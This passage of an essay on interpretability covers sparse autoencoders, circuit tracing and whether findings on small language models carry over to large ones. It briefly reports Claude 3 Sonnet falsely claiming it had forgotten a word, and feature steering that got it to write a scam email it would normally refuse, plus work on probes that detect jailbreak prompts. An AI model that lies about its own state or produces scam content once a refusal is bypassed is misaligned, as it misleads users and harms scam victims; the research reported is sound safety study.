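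The penalty has a side effect that researchers call shrinkage. Suppose $b$ is zero and $x$ is exactly $s$ times one dictionary direction of length one. The loss is then $(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = s - \lambda/2$, so the autoencoder underestimates the feature's strength.

Neither part of the loss measures whether a person can understand an entry or whether the model uses it. Researchers have no list of true features to check against, so they have to judge an SAE by indirect evidence, whatever the size of the model.

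### A transformer with one layer

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried sparse autoencoders on a transformer with one layer and 512 ordinary neurons. Anthropic's earlier work on tiny transformers had mostly left out such neurons, so this was about the simplest language model that nobody could explain. The team trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. Some of its features responded to Arabic script, DNA sequences or base64, a way of writing binary data as text. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a human evaluator who did not know which were which scored the features as much more interpretable than the neurons.

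The more important finding for the argument about scale is that the features recurred. The team trained a second transformer from a different random start and looked for each feature's closest match there. The median correlation between a feature and its match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. If models share features, researchers can learn about one model by studying another, as Anthropic pointed out at the time. But the two transformers had the same design and training data, so this was about the easiest possible test of shared features. Bricken and colleagues also recognised features that other researchers had reported in quite different models, which is broader but less systematic evidence.

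The team also used small models to rule out the alternative of training models without superposition. They trained some in which neurons typically activated one at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A toy example shows why. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and there are four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model gets that token right and has to guess among the other three the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, and this reasoning doesn't depend on the model being large.

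None of this showed whether SAEs would work on a model that people use, which Bricken and colleagues called one of the most important questions ahead. Their main worry was cost. At 100 dictionary entries per neuron, a layer with 10,000 neurons needs a million entries. Each entry has an encoder pattern and a decoder direction, each made up of 10,000 numbers, so the autoencoder has about 20 billion parameters. Rare features might also require training on a substantial fraction of the model's own training text. The autoencoder could end up costing more than the model it was meant to explain. The team was somewhat reassured by the frontier labs' experience with large engineering problems, and Anthropic wrote that the next main obstacle looked like "engineering rather than science".

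That is a good reason to try the method on a large model, though not necessarily a frontier one, since open-weight models with tens of billions of parameters already existed in 2023.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. It tested whether engineering problems, or some more fundamental difference in how large models operate, would stop the method from working. Sonnet was the middle model in its family, so Anthropic's best-known demonstration of SAEs was not on its most capable model, Claude 3 Opus, which the team used to grade the features.

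The team applied the SAEs to the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. It is smaller than a layer of neurons, which saves computation, and the team expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. In each of the three SAEs they trained, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But many features were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

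| Dictionary entries | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has eight times as many entries as the middle one, but only about 4.3 times as many live features.

For a given model and layer, the computation needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of entries times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues varied both and found that, with the best split between them, the loss fell approximately as a power law in computation. As computation increased, the best number of entries grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these curves to plan the largest run, much as developers plan the training of a language model. But the curves predict the training loss, which is only a stand-in for interpretability,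 and the team said they had little confidence that it was the best one.

### Rare concepts and the price of finding them

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To see what decides whether a concept gets a feature, they counted how often 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) appeared in text like the SAE's training data. Common names nearly always had a feature, and very rare ones did not.

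A name had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live features. That is roughly one mention per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and one per 12 million for the largest. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the three dictionaries gave approximately the same curve. Zipf's law may explain this. It says that the $n$-th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ times as common as the first. If a dictionary fills up with concepts in order of frequency, the rarest concept in a dictionary with $N$ live features will have a frequency proportional to $1/N$.

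So a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is about 85 times as many as the largest dictionary had. The team also reasoned that an SAE has to see each concept a certain number of times. If so, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features, and the computation grows roughly with the square of that number. Training 85 times the features would then take about 7,000 times the computation. The information can still be present when a feature is missing, because a model can combine features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

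This rule should worry an auditor, because a dangerous concept might well be rare in ordinary text. A large model helps in finding the rule, since a very small one won't represent many London boroughs, but the bias towards common features also shows up without a language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four kinds of SAE they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, chiefly the most common ones, while the best kind recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Explained variance, such as Sonnet's 65%, is therefore a poor guide to how many features a dictionary has missed.

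### What the larger model added

A typical feature in the one-layer transformer made a biology noun more likely after "the" in a text about biology. Sonnet's features were far more abstract. Its Golden Gate Bridge feature activated on descriptions of the bridge in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of it, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. Another feature activated on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on other bugs such as division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

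The team tested such interpretations by steering, which means fixing a feature at an artificially high or low strength while the model runs. Sonnet produced an error message for correct code when the team turned the bug feature up. When they turned it far down on faulty code, Sonnet gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. This is better evidence than a list of texts that activate the feature, because it shows that the feature affects what the model does.

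Some features were obviously related to safety, such as those for secrecy, treacherous turns, flattery and biological weapons. When the researchers set a feature for scam emails to ten times its usual maximum, Sonnet wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. In another test, they asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it falsely claimed that it had. When they turned up a feature for internal conflict, or one for honesty, it revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

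Nobody could have done these experiments on a one-layer transformer, because it can't debug a program or make a false claim about its own memory. The experiments required a model that can hold a conversation, write code and refuse some requests, but many models much weaker than the frontier can do all that. Templeton and colleagues compared Sonnet with the one-layer model and nothing in between, so their results don't show how large a model has to be before such features appear. Abstract features were also not entirely new, since Bricken and colleagues had already mentioned earlier research that found neurons for particular people and for emotions in models that process both images and text.

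The result that most clearly required a large model is that the method runs at that size and produces features people can understand. Before May 2024, people could reasonably fear that it would fail, and experiments on tiny models could not settle the question.

The team warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and wrote that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety in practice. They thought they might be orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they examined. Finding all the features in all the layers with current methods would take much more computation than training Sonnet did, which they said "won't be tenable". They also suspected that large models spread single features over several layers, which an SAE on one layer can't fully untangle. They thought this problem may begin in fairly small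 models and get worse with scale. That would be a reason to study large models, but the team did not measure whether the problem grows.

Working on a product also limited what Anthropic published. It withheld Sonnet's size and left the units off some plots, for reasons of safety and competition. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment or plot its results against model size.

### GPT-4 and the effect of model size

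OpenAI came closer to such a curve a month later. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-4 and on a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training set-up. They eliminated shrinkage by replacing the sparsity penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

They also reduced the number of dead entries by giving the encoder a better starting point and adding a term to the loss that reactivates dead entries. Without these changes, up to 90% of entries died in their tests. With them, only 7% died in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million entries. That left about 15 million live entries, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice the size.

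OpenAI's researchers developed all this partly on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. They noted that each result they presented was either similar on GPT-2 small and the GPT-4 models or came from only one of the two. For both, the training an SAE needed grew as a power of the number of entries, with an exponent of 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4. An old model that anyone can download was evidently good enough for much of the engineering. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) present the history of SAEs, from theory to toy network to practical tool, as a pattern for other interpretability research to follow.

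Gao and colleagues found that, with $k$ fixed at 32, SAEs for larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy, and their accuracy improved more slowly as the dictionary grew. This is the most direct evidence that SAEs get harder to use on larger models. But the change is gradual, and researchers could look for it in any family of models that comes in several sizes.

How far is a perfect copy of GPT-4's activations? For $k = 32$, the formula that the team fitted to GPT-4 works out at approximately

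$$\text{unexplained share of variance} \approx 0.20 + 1.5\,n^{-0.16},$$

where $n$ is the number of entries. With 16 million entries, the part that depends on $n$ is about 0.10, and halving it would take around 70 times as many entries. If the formula holds that far, the remaining 0.20 would not go away with any number. Gao and colleagues suggested that it might be noise, or structure of a kind that SAEs don't capture.

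They also replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's copy and ran the rest of the model on it. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. On a more common measure, which compares this damage with the damage from removing the activations altogether, the same SAE scores 98.2%. Even a bad copy scores well on this measure, because removing the residual stream does so much damage.

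One observation did depend on having a model like GPT-4 and could not have come from GPT-2 small. The researchers reported that when they sampled a feature's activations at random, many did not yet fit a single meaning, especially in GPT-4. They thought better techniques and larger dictionaries might fix this.

Google DeepMind has frontier models, but it built its main public SAE resource on open ones. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and for selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter version, because a full set of SAEs costs too much for most researchers outside industry. Google followed it in 2025 with Gemma Scope 2, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). This release covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion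 parameters, and includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of a part of the model from its input. The expense that Bricken and colleagues had worried about was real, but a lab could pay it once and share the SAEs, without involving a frontier model.

### Where the weaknesses turned up

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic research on the method. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported that SAEs had done worse than a much simpler tool on a task that matters for safety, and that they were giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

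The task was to recognise prompts from users with harmful intentions, including prompts with a jailbreak, text that tries to get around a model's safeguards. The simpler tool was a linear probe, a classifier that learns one direction in a model's activations from labelled examples. The team trained it on 4,046 examples, using activations from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and then tested it on unfamiliar data with new jailbreaks. Even on that data, it ranked almost every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature did worse. Those that used five or more features were almost perfect on familiar data but did less well on the new jailbreaks. The team had expected the SAE classifiers to generalise better than the probe, because they would rely on a few clean concepts, while the probe's direction could pick up accidental patterns in the data.

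To test SAEs fairly, the researchers trained the original Gemma Scope dictionaries further on chat data, because they suspected the dictionaries had missed features specific to conversations. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The SAEs also had an unplanned benefit, which was to help the researchers notice that the harmless examples contained questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers then cleaned up the data, which helped the linear probe as well.

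Anthropic and DeepMind built their probes from very different amounts of data, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In a few case studies on Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues made probes from the same handful of prompts they used to find a feature, and the features were usually better for steering. DeepMind trained its probe on thousands of labelled examples. An SAE is most attractive when nobody has such examples, or when nobody knows which concept to look for.

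Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect SAE might not give classifiers that generalise better than an ordinary probe, so the experiment's result counts more against interpretability in general than against SAEs. Smith and colleagues had not relied on this experiment alone. They also cited other groups' failures on other tasks, and thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, good uses for them should not be so hard to find. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one of the parallel projects they had in mind, reports no consistent improvement from adding SAEs to simpler classifiers, and reports that simple methods were about as good as SAEs at finding flaws in datasets.

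Other researchers questioned the scores behind much of the earlier optimism. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested Pythia models of many sizes and found that SAEs often get similar scores whether the model is trained or has random weights. Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised parts of the SAE, using Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted changes to the model.

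In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to the starting one, so the constraint is less restrictive than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that the usual scores are not enough to show that SAEs find something real, and the experiments don't prove that they find nothing real. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU.

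Researchers found the most damaging problems on models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, often long after the labs had scaled the method up. Some of these problems were visible from the start. Neel Nanda replicated the one-layer result in 2023 as an outside commentator and found that more than half of the entries in his dictionary hardly ever activated. Almost all of these had the same encoder pattern, and he could not work out what it meant.

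Frontier labs still contributed to this work, since DeepMind's experiment began with Gemma Scope's expensive dictionaries. SAEs might also do better against linear probes on a more capable model with cleaner concepts, but the GPT-4 results are discouraging because they suggest that dictionaries of a given size become less accurate as models grow.

Nanda, by then at DeepMind and a co-author of its negative results, summed up what the team had learned in a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He said that SAEs are "actually pretty great" for coming up with explanations nobody had expected, but do worse than simple tools when researchers already know the concept they want to detect or change. On this evidence, an auditor checking a model for a known kind of deception would do better to start with a linear probe.

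## Whether circuits found in small models hold in large ones

A probe or a dictionary can locate a concept in a model's activations, but researchers need a circuit to explain what the model does with it. Circuits also allow a more direct test of the claim that large models differ in kind from small ones, because researchers can identify a mechanism in a small model and look for it in a larger one.

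### Induction heads, from two layers to forty

Researchers have followed induction heads further from small models into large ones than any other mechanism. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then gathers information from the positions whose keys match. Predicting "Byron" after the four tokens "Ada Byron met Ada" takes two attention heads in different layers.

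1. In an earlier layer, a "previous token" head adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "Byron" now holds the information that "Ada" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" searches for a position whose record says "Ada". The position of "Byron" fits, so the head copies "Byron" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

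The second head uses the first head's output, so the circuit needs two layers. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing common phrases doesn't help.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines whether induction heads produce most in-context learning in transformers of any size. It covers 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and measures how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window early in training. Induction heads formed in the same window.

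For small models, the team had stronger evidence than timing. They changed the architecture so that each key included some of the previous token's key, which lets a single layer form induction heads. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. The team also removed attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all, and found that induction heads produced almost all in-context learning in small models without MLP layers.

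"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports the effects of removing attention heads from small models, but not from its larger series of models. It also uses only about 15 training snapshots of each larger model, compared with 200 of each small one. The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in the larger models is that the two appear at the same time, that the larger models resemble the small ones, and that a few individual heads fit the explanation. In the 13-billion-parameter model, for example, one head that copies random sequences also attends to the matching words when a sentence appears in English, French and German. Olsson and colleagues call this evidence correlational and suggest that other circuits combining several heads may form at the same moment, since a larger model has more heads to build them from.

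The similarity between model sizes could also be misleading. The advantage of about 0.4 nats was nearly the same in a tiny model and the largest one. But the large model already predicts the 50th token much better, and further gains from there are probably harder, so equal scores could come from different mechanisms. The missing evidence was a removal experiment on a model with 13 billion parameters, which would take effort and computing power but not a frontier model.

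Architecture, as well as size, can alter a circuit. In GPT-2, the team saw signs of a second kind of induction head, which takes the position of the earlier "Ada" and moves one step forward. Anthropic's models could not do this because they handle positions differently.

### One circuit through a family of models

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits more systematically, using open-weight Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points in training. One of the four tasks was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

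To find a circuit, the researchers scored every connection in the model by its estimated effect on the answer, then kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They replaced everything outside the set with activations from a sentence with the opposite answer, in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still outputs "Mary" for the original sentence, the circuit is enough to do the task.

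The circuit for this task has three stages. Induction heads and similar heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. A second group of heads uses this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output, while some heads lower the score of the repeated one. The team worked this out in the 160-million-parameter model and then measured how much each stage mattered in models up to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last stage. The circuits differed slightly. For example, the larger models used a type of head that the 160-million-parameter model did not. Circuit size also correlated with model size, at 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

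The individual heads were much less stable than the algorithm. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed level. Researchers can therefore use what they learned about the algorithm in one model to study another, but they have to identify again which heads implement it, sometimes even for a later version of the same model.

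These tasks were easy by design. Every model except the smallest ended up about equally good at them, so the results cannot show how large models do things that small models can't. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of algorithms, would show different trends. Their measure also started from the smaller model's circuit, so if a stage accounts for 60% of an effect in the larger model, the measure would not reveal what else might contribute.

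### An ability missing at 7 billion parameters

A year earlier, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind had chosen a task that small models fail. Their paper, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla picked the correct letter 68% of the time on a standard test with four options. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about what guessing would give, but 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The smaller model seems to have known some of the answers but been unable to match them to their letters.

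The researchers used tools that others had developed on small models. Since every attention head and MLP layer adds to the residual stream, they could calculate how much each one contributes directly to the score of the correct letter. They could also copy a component's activations from one question into another and check whether the answer changed. Of Chinchilla's 5,200 components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect, and copying the activations of all 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance.

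Some of these heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it to the output. For ordinary questions, the team could compress each head's queries, keys and values into three dimensions without loss of performance. The queries and keys seemed to represent something like "the nth item in a list". But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. The team did not study how Chinchilla decides which answer is right.

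This is good evidence for studying large models, since nobody could have found the circuit in the 7-billion-parameter version. It is weaker evidence for studying frontier models, because Chinchilla dated from 2022 and OpenAI had released GPT-4 before the paper came out. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the ability appeared only at large scale because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard for a network to learn. If they are right, a small model with more suitable training data might well have a circuit for the task.

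The interpretability tools scaled to large models better than researchers' understanding of the circuits did. Later work found similar gaps in explanations of very small models, so the partial explanation is not clear evidence that large models are messier.

### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Attention heads and MLP layers are coarse parts that each do many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic method that builds circuits from features instead. Anthropic developed the method largely on a small 18-layer model, then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight production model.

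Their tool is a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates all of a model's MLP layers at once. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The imitation of layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} D^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features at layer $\ell'$ and the matrix $D^{\ell' \to \ell}$ turns them into a contribution to layer $\ell$. The real MLP layers are hard to follow, but the imitation consists of features that people can often label.

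For a given prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and add an error term wherever the imitation differs from the real model. The influence of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the strength of $s$ times a connection weight, and the input to $t$ is the sum of these influences. The resulting graph runs from the words of the prompt to the answer, often with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by only 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand and test the graph by changing features in the real model.

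*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), gives one of the simplest examples. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This shows that Haiku uses the intermediate step through Texas, although the graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

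The small model's graphs for addition had the same structure as Haiku's. Given 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the two combine to give 95. The patterns were clearer in Haiku, so the researchers used it for their illustrations. Haiku's features were also often more abstract. But Haiku's transcoder copied its model less accurately than the small model's transcoder did, even with three times as many features.

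| Largest transcoder | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. The increase was especially large for languages with different alphabets, such as English and Chinese. To measure sharing, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese and recorded which features were active in each version. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and compared the result with the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs.

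The larger model shared more features, which is a real change inside the model and probably matters for what it can do. But the smaller model shared features too, so the difference looks like one of degree. Two models are too few to show whether sharing grows steadily with size or jumps at some point.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Understanding a graph took a few hours of human work for a prompt of only tens of words. A success rate for Haiku alone isn't enough to tell whether the model's size caused the failures.

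Researchers outside Anthropic have also used the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

### Other ways to cut up a model

Circuit tracing takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moves between words but not why the model moved it. This can hide an essential step. For example, when Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in French, a crucial interaction seemed to run through attention and did not appear in the graph.

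Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, dealt with exactly this part. The score that decides how much a head at position $d$ attends to position $s$ has the form

$$x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s),$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the activations at the two positions and $\Omega$ is a matrix built from the head's weights. The right-hand side splits $\Omega$ into separate channels, each with a direction $u_k$ for the query, a direction $v_k$ for the key and a strength $\sigma_k$. The method checks what every earlier part of the model wrote into every channel, and removes the most influential contributions until the head stops attending to that position. The removed contributions are the signals that caused it to attend there. Repeating this for the parts that sent the signals produces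 a circuit for a single prompt, without a transcoder.

The team applied it to the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, Pythia with 160 million parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. The circuits differed with the form of the sentence. In GPT-2 they depended strongly on the order of the names, and in Pythia on small changes of wording. An analysis that averages over many sentences, as most earlier ones did, can blend several mechanisms into one. Explanations that hold only for some forms of input, like the one that broke down when Chinchilla's labels changed, therefore also occur in models several hundred times smaller.

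An automated test found a reliable short description for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. Size alone doesn't explain these differences, because GPT-2 Small and the Pythia model are about equally large but differ by 13 points. Circuit sizes don't show a clear trend either. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", Gemma's circuits had 8 parts on average, against 27 in GPT-2 and 33 in Pythia, the reverse of the trend Tigges and colleagues found within one model family. Franco and colleagues also traced nearly the same Dallas sentence in Gemma, which answered "Austin" as well. Researchers can study that sort of recall in a model that runs on an ordinary graphics card.

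Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object to starting from activations. A transcoder replaces part of the network with a different kind of function, so its features are hard to relate to the network's weights. That makes it hard to edit the weights with predictable results or to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar text.

Their alternative is to split each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices:

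$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

The method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can handle superposition. Training optimizes the pieces so that any one input needs only a few of them. The model must also give nearly the same output when the unneeded pieces are wholly or partly removed, even when an adversary chooses the most damaging removals. Without the adversary, a set of pieces might pass the test only because the errors from removing them happened to cancel.

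The team decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and used the result to edit by hand how the model predicts words for emotions. The pieces it found in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. If that holds generally, a single attention head is often the wrong unit of analysis, and studies that compare models head by head will make their circuits look less alike than they are. The work also bears on the argument about scale, because one of the newest methods in the field began on a model smaller than GPT-2 Small, just as the circuit work of 2021 began with two-layer models.

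### Whether large models are easier to read

Evidence that circuits carry over to larger models does not show whether those models are easier or harder to interpret. A large model could have the same mechanisms as a small one but too many of them to analyze, or it could have new mechanisms that are easier to understand.

In about 2017, Chris Olah, who worked on InceptionV1 and later co-founded Anthropic, drew a curve for a talk showing how easy he expected models to be to interpret as they became more capable. The curve starts high, because very simple models are easy to interpret. It drops into a valley of confused abstractions for somewhat stronger models, which have half-learned concepts that correspond to nothing a person has in mind. It rises again near human-level performance, where the concepts become crisp, then falls as models develop concepts that people don't have.

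If this is right, it gives Anthropic an argument that the 2023 essay did not make. Researchers limited to middling models would be working at the bottom of the valley, and might give up on methods that would succeed on better models. But Olah himself has warned against taking the curve too seriously. He called it a vague intuition, though he did think that models in some cases become harder to understand and then easier. For language models, he thought superposition was the main influence, and that language was quite different from vision because its features are much sparser.

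Neel Nanda doubted that the curve fits language models at all. One reply was that one-layer transformers, which are easy to interpret, belong to the first part of the curve, and that current models may not have left the valley yet. That may be true, but it makes the curve very hard to refute, because its defenders can say that any model that proves hard to interpret is in the valley.

The evidence is better for vision models. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used more than 120,000 human responses to test how well people could make sense of 767 units in nine models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret. None of the later, stronger models was more interpretable than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest appeared to be less interpretable. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1,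 the model Olah's team had used for its early circuit work.

The study tested units one at a time, and superposition makes single units a poor guide to what a model represents. It is therefore stronger evidence against the hope that scale alone produces crisp neurons than against the hope that it produces crisp features. In language models, the cross-language results support Olah's view. A weak model might represent "cheese" and "fromage" separately, while a stronger one has a single concept for both, and Haiku does seem to have moved toward shared concepts. The doubled reconstruction error is evidence against his view.

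These findings are compatible because "easier to read" can refer to one concept or to the whole model. A particular concept may be easier to find in a more capable model because it is cleaner and more general there. But an auditor who wants to rule out anything dangerous has to account for the whole model, and the unexplained part seems to grow as models become more capable.

### Where to test the tools

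Researchers who publish interpretability results on small models often hear the objection that nothing proves the results apply to large ones. Similarly, a company that makes climbing gear for very high cliffs has to test it on high cliffs, even though low ones are easier to climb and nobody may reach the top during the tests. The argument assumes only that people will eventually use the tools on large models, so it holds even if large models are no easier to interpret.

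The argument for studying small models is that researchers can check the results. They can train a small network on a Boolean formula or modular arithmetic, where they know the correct computation and can sometimes trace everything the network has learned. This lets them tell when a tool's account of the network is wrong. Defenders of this approach like to cite the cancer researcher Judah Folkman, whose drugs had cured tumours in mice. When asked what that meant for patients, he claimed only that he could probably cure mice, but drugs based on his idea now treat millions of people.

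Nobody knows the true circuits inside Haiku, so checks on a large model have to be indirect. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the real model and the version used for tracing in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. This shows that the tool is imperfect, but it doesn't identify which of the tool's explanations are wrong.

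The case for small models is stronger for inventing methods and finding their errors, because a tool that fails where the answer is known deserves little trust where it isn't. But success on a toy problem does not guarantee success on a real model, and the Chinchilla study was worth doing for that reason alone. Researchers usually start with small models and then move to larger ones, as Anthropic did when it went from an 18-layer model to Haiku. The climbing argument supports studying large models, but studying the largest is necessary only if they differ from all the others in some way.

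### Models built to be read

Some researchers prefer to change the models rather than improve the tools. Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter model has a layer of labelled concepts. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) force the model to compute with sparse features.

They put a bottleneck in front of every MLP layer. The bottleneck rewrites the layer's input as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. The MLP layers can only use these features, whereas with an SAE it is always uncertain whether the model uses the features that the SAE finds. The attention layers have no such bottleneck.

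Storing a huge dictionary for every layer would normally be far too expensive. The team's solution was to calculate the directions when they are needed. Each feature has a number, which the computer writes in binary. Each coordinate of the feature's direction is then $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, depending on whether a certain selection of those binary digits contains an even or an odd number of ones. With a suitable choice of selections, the overlap between any two directions is never more than

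$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{1}{d}.$$

That is about 0.045 for the larger of the two trained models, which has 1.3 billion parameters and 2,048 dimensions. The model still stores many more features than it has dimensions, but its designers set the limit on interference in advance.

The features did at least as well as those of an SAE on an ordinary model in several tests, including steering. But the larger model needed 20 billion tokens of training to reach roughly the loss that an ordinary model reached with 3 billion. Mack and colleagues estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as for an ordinary model of similar ability. That is far less than the 100 to 1,000 times they cite for models in which most of the weights are zero, but it would still be a large increase for a company's largest training run.

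This research does require people to train their own models, as Anthropic's footnote says interpretability does. But the models can be small enough for a team of five to train, three of whom list themselves as independent researchers. A frontier developer is needed only to build a frontier model this way, and it would have to decide to do so before training begins.

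## Dangers and abilities that appear only in capable models

The third step in Anthropic's argument is that some dangers exist only in capable models, so researchers need those models to study them. If a small model can't plan a deception, studying it won't reveal how a more capable model plans one, however good interpretability tools become. This step could justify more than the first two do, because it concerns what researchers are trying to explain and not just their tools. But it applies only to dangers and abilities that weaker models really lack, and only for as long as they lack them.

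### Sudden abilities and how to score them

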